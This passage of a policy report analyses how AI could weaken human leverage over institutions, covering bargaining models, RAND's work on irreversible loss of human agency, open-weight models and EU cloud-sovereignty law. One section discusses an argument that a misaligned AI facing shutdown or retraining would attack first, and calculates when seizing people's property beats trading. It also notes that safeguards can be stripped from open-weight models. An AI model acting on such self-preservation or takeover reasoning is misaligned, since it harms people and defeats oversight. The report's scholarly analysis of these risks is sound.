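Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took most of the oil money until governments in developing countries captured it during the 1970s. If they are right, the political effect of income from AI depends heavily on who collects it. A government that loses its workers' taxes while the profits go to companies abroad becomes poorer, but no less dependent on its own people.

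Some oil-rich countries are exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but a commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. Drago and Laine also cite a more useful 2019 study, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

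The evidence therefore suggests that oil has helped autocrats stay in power, at least since 1980, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. In the 2018 version of his review, Ross notes considerable disagreement about the mechanisms, so even where oil does harm, the main cause may not be that the government stops depending on taxes. Oil also replaces only taxes, and every oil state has still needed human soldiers, clerks and engineers. We therefore can't learn from the history of oil states what would happen to a government that needed none of these people.

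### Does being needed keep institutions responsive?

Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved, but this gave those people very little influence. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies were rigidly hierarchical, although they presumably needed most of their members to farm. Drago and Laine think that industrial states treated people better because they needed educated workers, well-off consumers and scientists free to experiment. They also say that power spread more widely when iron weapons replaced bronze ones. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield, whereas iron was common enough to arm whole armies. These broad patterns may have other causes, and Drago and Laine accept that Enlightenment ideas mattered too.

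Institutions also serve some people who aren't useful to them. Democracies, for example, pay pensions to people who have stopped working. But pensioners can vote and have relatives whose work the state still needs, so their treatment doesn't show how the state would treat people if it needed nobody's work.

Several critics in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* think that good AI advice would prevent the disempowerment it describes. If AI systems reliably do what their individual users want, people can ask them whether a change would make them lose power and how to avoid that. One critic found it hard to believe that shareholders and government leaders would never ask. On this view, the likelier danger is that a few people use AI to take power from everyone else.

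Defenders of the paper argued that competition could make it too hard to stop, even for people who see where they are heading. They also argued that organizations deploy most AI, and that even prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them. One defender imagined an AI adviser that confirms the danger, refuses to help reform the government because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

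The two sides disagree partly about who would lose influence. If a small group keeps control of AI, some people still have influence, but most have lost theirs. Advice also can't replace leverage, because the hospital's planners could get excellent advice on how to negotiate and still have nothing the managers need.

### How much must AI need people?

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when trade with AI can leave people better off than they were before AI. People and AI divide one unit of resources between them. The AI side acts as though it has goals, and in the simplest version it cares nothing for people. Three quantities matter:

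- **θ** is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without human help. It runs from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (full independence).
- **x_h** is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- **x̄** is the share that sustains human labour and institutions. If people get less than this, the AI loses their help.

Without people, the AI has all the resources but works at productivity θ, so it produces θ times its maximum. With their help, it works at full productivity but gives up a share *x*, so it produces 1 − *x* times its maximum. It gains from the arrangement only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, which means that *x* must be less than 1 − θ. People gain only if *x* is greater than x_h, and they can supply their help only if *x* is at least x̄. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

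θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition, because a more capable AI produces proportionally more both with and without people.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People then need only a quarter of the resources to live as well as before, so x_h is 0.25. If x̄ is no larger, the limit is θ = 0.75. At θ = 0.5, the AI would give up to half of the resources to people, and any human share between 0.25 and 0.5 benefits both sides. At θ = 0.9, it would give up at most 0.1, which is too little to make people better off.

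The limit can change. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, x_h would fall to 0.1 and the limit would rise to 0.9. If sustaining human labour and institutions took 0.4 of the resources, the limit would fall to 0.6, however productive people were. At θ = 1, trade can't help people, because the AI gets nothing from them and loses whatever they receive.

Some economists expect people to keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and it will be best used where its advantage is greatest. Mohseni accepts that human work might still add something in that case, which would keep θ below 1. But at θ = 0.95, that work is worth only 5% of the AI's maximum output, while people in this example need 25% of the resources.

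### Losing out before the limit

The limit shows whether a good deal for both sides exists, but people may not get that deal. In Nash bargaining, each side is guaranteed only its disagreement point. AI might make people's disagreement point worse than life before AI, for example by outbidding them for land and energy. An AI with very strong bargaining power would leave people with either their disagreement point or the share x̄ that keeps them working, whichever is better for them.

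Suppose again that AI makes resources four times as productive and that x̄ is 0.1. By Mohseni's formula, a share of 0.1 leaves people about 52% as well off as they were before AI. If they would be only 50% as well off without an agreement, they are better off accepting that share, even if the AI can produce almost nothing without them.

Mohseni describes one hypothetical path where the AI's independence and bargaining power both grow and resources become three times as productive in human hands. The limit on this path is θ = 0.67, but people are already worse off than before AI when θ is about 0.34. In a separate test of 16,384 combinations of assumptions, a deal good for both sides was possible in 62% of cases, but the two sides reached one in only 37% of cases if the AI didn't care about people. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and aren't predictions.

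People also lose leverage if the AI can easily replace one group with another. Suppose it needs technicians, and two identical towns can supply them. Each town would rather accept slightly less than lose the contract, so they bid each other down until the winner gets no more than it would have without a deal. This happens no matter how badly the AI needs technicians, unless the towns form a coalition. Competition between AI systems to work with people raises the human share, but only up to 1 − θ.

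Treating humanity as one party hides these differences. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the computing supplies that the AI needs. They stay better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. By θ = 0.5, everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal about them to do the same. The gap arises because the example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If they had the same bargaining power as the 5% and no more to lose, they wouldn't need the AI to care about them at θ = 0.5. Being easy to replace is a good reason to expect less bargaining power, but the size of the gap depends on the values the example assumes.

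### Fear, care and insatiable goals

An AI that doesn't need people might still give them enough if they could hurt it. Suppose θ is 0.9 and people could destroy a fifth of the AI's maximum output if talks failed. The AI would then give up as much as 0.3 of the resources, which is more than the 0.25 people need. Oman's rulers may have made a similar calculation about revolt. But such an AI would do better without people, and the same sabotage would destroy a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output.

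Once people have neither kind of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures how much it cares by the weight, from 0 to 1, that it puts on people's welfare rather than on its own goal. If x_h is 0.25 and the AI is fully independent, this weight must exceed 0.28 when the AI's capability is 1, 0.80 when it is 10, and 0.98 when it is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows.

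This last result assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that the more capable it becomes, the more it values extra resources relative to people. When Mohseni dropped this assumption, none of the 16,384 cases required a weight of 0.9 or more. The limit on θ doesn't depend on the assumption.

An AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people would then be no worse off than before AI, though they would lose the benefits it had brought them. He is less hopeful if the AI wants what people have, and notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People have property rights and courts, which horses did not, but somebody has to enforce those rights. If AI systems do the enforcing, people depend on how those systems treat them. Proposals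 to give AI legal rights so that it can trade with people also work only while the AI gains enough from the trade.

For this report, the model's most questionable assumption is that AI has goals of its own. Mohseni replies that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and the weight measures how much the controllers care about everyone else. That version fits the hospital's scheduler much better. Mohseni also assumes, without trying to prove it, that θ rises as AI improves, and does not estimate its current value. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, θ could stop rising before it reaches the limit.

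### When lost power becomes irreversible

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), at the research organization RAND, look for the point at which people could no longer recover the power to make decisions together. Their paper, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and minimal if it would lose that ability if any member left.

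Suppose a hospital board has seven members, all people, and decides by majority. Any four members can settle a matter, so there are 35 minimal decisive coalitions. If AI systems take over four of the seats, people still belong to 34 of those coalitions, but the AI systems can settle any matter without them, and the three remaining people are too few to settle one on their own. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them.

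They describe three ways people can lose power. Organizations can remove people from decisions or give AI systems a say, and the board in this example has done both. AI can also control the agenda. If an AI system cuts a hundred possible budgets to three before an all-human board votes, people have lost some power, but counting the votes would not reveal it.

In the formal end state, one minimal coalition decides everything. This is also true of a human dictatorship, and many dictators have fallen, so reaching the end state doesn't by itself make the loss permanent. Boudreaux gives other reasons it might be irreversible in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). Institutions could face the same lost skills and removal costs as the hospital, and AI systems in control would also have to choose to give power back.

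Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking or that the recommendations have improved. It is also weak evidence of whether people could take over again, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat as a separate question from how much influence people have now. For example, hospital managers who approve every rota without reading it can still regain their influence if the hospital employs people who know how to plan rotas.

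People can more easily recover power over a government that still needs them. Dictators have fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds or officials stopped carrying out orders, and those refusals worked because the dictators had nobody else to do the job. A ruler with an AI army and an AI civil service would not depend on soldiers and officials in this way.

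## Ways to reduce one-sided dependence

Emerson's four balancing operations cover every way to shrink a power advantage, so any plan to make people less dependent on an AI provider has to use at least one of them. A hospital, for example, can want the service less, find other ways to do the same work, give the provider something to lose, or join with other customers so that the provider can't turn to another customer instead. All four have drawbacks, and sometimes the leverage only moves to a different company.

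### Wanting less

In Emerson's terms, a hospital withdraws if its managers decide to settle for an adequate rota rather than the best one AI can produce. A legislature could do something similar by reserving certain decisions, such as prison sentences, for people.

The main drawback of keeping human workers is that rivals who don't can charge less. If an insurer that keeps human claims handlers has to charge €105 for a policy that its rivals sell for €100, it will lose customers until it stops using them. If a regulator makes every insurer keep human handlers, they can all charge €105 without losing business to one another. Policyholders then pay the extra €5, and the rule stops working if they can buy from an insurer abroad.

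Governments face a harder version of this choice. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from the law-and-economics think tank ICLE, accepts that states may want to keep foreign technology out of a few core functions. But it warns that they could then lack state-of-the-art AI in defence and intelligence, where second-best tools may not be good enough.

Withdrawal can also be less complete than it looks. A judge may write every sentence unaided but rely on an AI system to find the relevant cases. There is little evidence on whether organizations can go without useful AI for long. The Stanford endoscopy unit gave up its detection device easily, but the device wasn't helping.

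### Spare planners and fire drills

A hospital can keep other ways of producing a rota even if it wants the service as much as ever. In the earlier example, the hospital lost 5 units a day for two years after losing the scheduler, or 3,650 units in total, because it had no planners left. If it had kept one planner's skills current, at a cost of 0.5 units a day, that planner could have trained the others in six months, and the loss would have fallen to about 910 units. Keeping the planner costs about 180 units a year and saves about 2,740 if the service stops, so it is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a stoppage is above roughly one in 15.

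A finance director who counts only the hours the spare planner works will undervalue the post, because a stronger fallback can help the hospital negotiate a better price even if the hospital never uses it.

The planner has to build real rotas, perhaps for one ward, since people lose skills they don't use. The hospital also has to find out whether the fallback works. A one-day drill would reveal missing phone numbers and unreadable files, but not whether staff could keep going for six months. Longer drills cost more and may put patients at risk. The EU already makes computing providers that are critical to the financial sector test their response to incidents, but a bank could go through many such tests without learning whether it can work without the provider.

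Customers can leave a provider more easily if they can take their data with them. The EU's Data Act has rules meant to help customers switch between cloud providers, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law, acknowledges that those rules don't create more competitive European services to switch to. The rules also help a hospital less if what its old scheduler learned is in the model's weights rather than in a file the hospital can take with it.

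The same proposal would encourage public bodies to use several providers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The hospital would have to pay for a second contract and keep testing the service. It would gain little if both providers rented the same data centre or answered to the same government.

### How far behind open-weight models are

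The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download a copy and keep running it. No provider can switch that copy off. The user mainly gives up the newest capabilities.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, because the lag increases every day until someone releases a better open model. AI companies may have reached these scores even earlier with models they kept private.

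Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests. If so, the larger gap is closer to what users would notice.

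By Raschka's measure, a hospital that lost the best closed model and switched to Kimi would have roughly the capability it could have rented at the start of September. That is probably more than it needs for staff rotas, so an open model sharply limits what a closed provider can demand for that work. A ministry defending its networks against people who use the newest models would be much worse off after the same switch.

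Someone still has to supply the computers that run an open model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allows other companies to host the model. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). But a hospital that runs its open model on an American company's cloud still depends on that company, and on the chips and electricity behind it. Smaller models reduce this problem. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year or less.

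Users also depend on developers for the next version. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with the full recipe for its training data, so users can run and adapt these models but can't easily rebuild them. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, Kimi's users would keep the versions they had, but those would slowly become outdated. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its data and code as well as its weights.

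Open weights also create risks for everyone else. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, including those against helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Europe tries to extend its network

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order that cut off Fable 5, the European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe couldn't afford to depend on others for "the technologies that keep our hospitals running" (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there, while three American companies held over 70%.

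The centrepiece of the package is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The package also includes a second law to support chip-making, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in energy. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) puts the headline sums at €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for chip-making, €100 billion for AI, cloud services and very large computing centres, and €2 billion for open-source software. The Commission hopes to raise most of this money from private investors, using public funds to draw them in.

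The act would also change what governments buy. It sorts cloud services into four assurance levels. The lowest mainly requires a provider to keep data in the EU. The second allows a foreign-controlled provider if it sets up a separate European structure and guards against outside interference. The third excludes foreign-controlled companies unless the Commission recognizes their home country, and the fourth excludes them altogether. ICLE cites the Commission's estimate that the top two levels would apply to about 10% of public-sector uses. Bidders would also get credit for contributing to European industry, but the Commission suggests capping this at 15 points out of 120.

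Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, doubts that these contracts would help European suppliers much. The Commission estimates that foreign companies would lose access to 1% to 10% of government cloud contracts. The Commission spent €180 million in a recent tender for independent cloud services, while member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with large American companies. No European bidder could meet the strictest requirement, which ruled out hardware under non-European control. The proposed act drops that requirement.

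Critics disagree about whether the act goes too far or not far enough. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) presents an international technology industry association's objection that the act is discriminatory and risks severely fragmenting the market. In *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, Lauwereys (2026) reports that CISPE, which represents European cloud companies, fears greater dependence on US technology and warns that most independent European providers can't meet the act's conditions. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) expect the act to preserve the status quo, partly because about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at the lowest level.

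ICLE adds that no ownership rule would have kept Europeans connected to Fable 5 in June, because the US government controlled access to the model. This seems right, and it shows a gap in the package. More European data centres would help Europeans run open-weight models, but wouldn't give them a European model as good as the best American ones. New data centres also need electricity, and ICLE notes that the act's promised 12-month limit on permits doesn't cover connection to the power grid.

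The Cloud and AI Development Act has not yet changed anyone's alternatives. The European Parliament debated the package in June, and Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) describes members pressing in November for greater European control over essential technologies. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still lists the act as legislation in progress.

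### From a foreign provider to a domestic one

Suppose a foreign scheduling service is worth 100 to a hospital, the only domestic one is worth 80, and the hospital's own fallback is worth 10. Ignoring prices, the hospital's dependence on its provider is the value of the service minus the value of the next best option. The government then bars foreign providers.

| Rule | Hospital's provider | Next best option | Dependence on the provider |
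|---|---|---|---|
| Any provider allowed | Foreign, worth 100 | Domestic, worth 80 | 20 |
| Foreign providers barred, one domestic provider | Domestic, worth 80 | Own fallback, worth 10 | 70 |
| Foreign providers barred, two equal domestic providers | Domestic, worth 80 | The other domestic provider, worth 80 | 0 |

With one domestic provider, the hospital has a worse service and depends on its supplier more than three times as much as before. The ban ends the foreign company's leverage but gives the hospital none. With two equal domestic providers, the hospital depends on neither, though the service is still worse than the one it lost.

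CISPE's warning makes the middle row more plausible, because if few European companies can meet the conditions, customers will have few to choose from. Meyers says similar national schemes have mostly benefited each large country's own cloud companies. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* warns that local providers sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive. Irion points out that the act doesn't expressly stop providers from using customers' data to train AI within the EU, so a hospital that moved its records out of a foreign company's control could still have a European company train AI on them.

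A government might still reasonably prefer a domestic provider, because patients can vote for the government that regulates it but have no vote in Washington. But this helps the hospital only if the government uses its authority to hold down prices or guarantee service.

### Giving the provider something to lose

Emerson's third operation makes the stronger party want more of what the weaker one supplies. A hospital could hold back part of each year's payment until the provider delivers a usable copy of all records. A famous teaching hospital could also let the provider advertise that it uses the provider's scheduler, which costs the hospital almost nothing and gives the provider a reason to avoid a public quarrel. Neither measure will matter much to a company with thousands of customers. A long contract meant to secure the provider's loyalty can also trap the hospital.

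States have more to offer. Meyers says Europe's technological dependence is one-sided, so a hostile American administration has little reason to worry about Europe's response. He wants Europe to develop technologies that the rest of the world can't do without. ICLE proposes that Europe host enough of the data centres and power supplies used for advanced AI that cutting Europe off would hurt the companies that rely on them.

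This could fail if whoever gives the orders has no stake, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. ICLE expects American companies to resist, litigate and delay if their government orders them to act against an ally. They may, but data centres in Europe would protect European users only if the companies' losses mattered to officials in Washington. The investment is also slow, and the company that owns a data centre in Europe may still be American.

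### Letting AI systems own things

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, apply a similar idea to AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider future AIs whose goals conflict with people's. If people can switch off or retrain such an AI whenever they like, it has a reason to attack first, and people who expect this have a reason to disable it first. Neither side can trust the other to keep the peace, even though both would prefer it.

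Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let these AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then earn money by working for people and spend it on its own goals, so it would lose future income by attacking them. People would lose the AI's work if they destroyed it. They argue that promises to treat AIs well wouldn't be enough because people might break them, whereas both sides gain by continuing to trade.

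They make an exception for AIs that need nothing from people, since trade gives such an AI no reason to keep the peace. The same problem could arise before an AI reaches that point. Suppose trade is worth 3 units a year to an AI, while seizing what people own would bring a one-time gain of 10 and end the trade. Peace is worth 30 if the AI expects to need people for ten more years, but only 9 if it expects to need them for three, in which case it does better to attack now.

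Property might also shorten the time an AI needs people. The hospital's provider keeps its advantage over the scheduler partly because the scheduler runs on the provider's computers. A scheduler that could save money and rent its own computers would no longer have to rely on that provider. The proposal therefore gives an AI a stake in trading with people but also more alternatives to any particular person or company. Today's hospital scheduler may have no goals of its own, so a contract would probably just benefit whoever controls the scheduler.

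### Buying and bargaining together

Suppose 200 hospitals each pay a provider 1 unit a year, and the provider's total income is 1,000 units. One hospital that threatens to leave puts 0.1% of that income at risk, but if all 200 threaten to leave together, they put 20% at risk, so the provider has a much stronger reason to listen.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) proposes that public bodies jointly buy cloud and AI services and share computing capacity. The Commission expects the act to increase member states' collective bargaining power. In Emerson's terms, joint purchasing is a coalition because it takes away the seller's other customers. Sharing capacity extends the network, because an agency that can use a neighbour's idle machines needs the seller less. Public bodies told the Commission they favoured sharing for that reason. The summary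 contains forecasts but no record of concessions that such groups have won.

Joint purchasing takes time, since hospitals have to agree on what they want and some will have to change their systems. Members may also leave when a provider offers them a private discount, or when their government wants to support a national company. The coalition must also control something the provider can't get elsewhere, and a group of buyers controls only its own payments. A provider with spare capacity would miss that money, but one with more demand than it could serve, as Moonshot had in July, could replace it by serving customers who were waiting.

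People who produce information could form coalitions too. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain with AI companies through representative organizations. These would negotiate both payment and how companies may use the data. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and most of the value goes to whoever can gather and process it on a large scale.

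For example, suppose three newspapers have archives covering the same council meetings, and an AI company would pay up to 90 for any one of them but nothing for a duplicate. If the papers sell separately, they undercut each other until the price is close to zero, like the identical towns in Mohseni's example. If all three bargain together and split the gain evenly with the company, they get 45, or 15 each. If one paper stays out, the company can make it compete with the other two, and the price falls close to zero again. The two could still charge for anything only they have, such as interviews the third paper never did.

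The newspapers' agreement is also useless if the company can copy their articles from a website that reposts them. Vincent and colleagues urge producers to block this "backdoor access" and license their work in ways that prevent it, though the newspapers lose some readers as a result. Sellers who agree on a price may be breaking the law, so Vincent and colleagues also want competition authorities to clarify or expand the exceptions that allow such groups.

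Their paper is a proposal, so it doesn't show that such a coalition could hold together. AI companies have already trained on a great deal of existing work, and a coalition can't withdraw what a model has learned. It would have more leverage if it withheld new data, such as news or medical records, as long as AI companies still needed people to supply it. Vincent and colleagues don't think open models make such bargaining unnecessary, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because profiting from an open model can take a lot of capital.

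### Minding it less

A hospital's managers might also stop minding their dependence. They could come to see annual price rises as normal, or decide that planning rotas was never a proper job for a hospital. Emerson calls this cost reduction, and it leaves the hospital as dependent as before.

Some "sovereign" cloud services could make customers more comfortable without reducing the provider's leverage. American companies now offer European customers local data storage, encryption and joint ventures with European firms. If only the customer holds the key, encryption prevents the provider from handing over readable records, but it doesn't keep the service running if the provider stops supplying software. CISPE calls European-branded services that still rely on American cloud companies "sovereignty washing". A hospital that signs up for one should ask how long it could keep its wards open if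 the American partner withdrew. If the answer is the same as before, the new contract hasn't reduced the provider's leverage.
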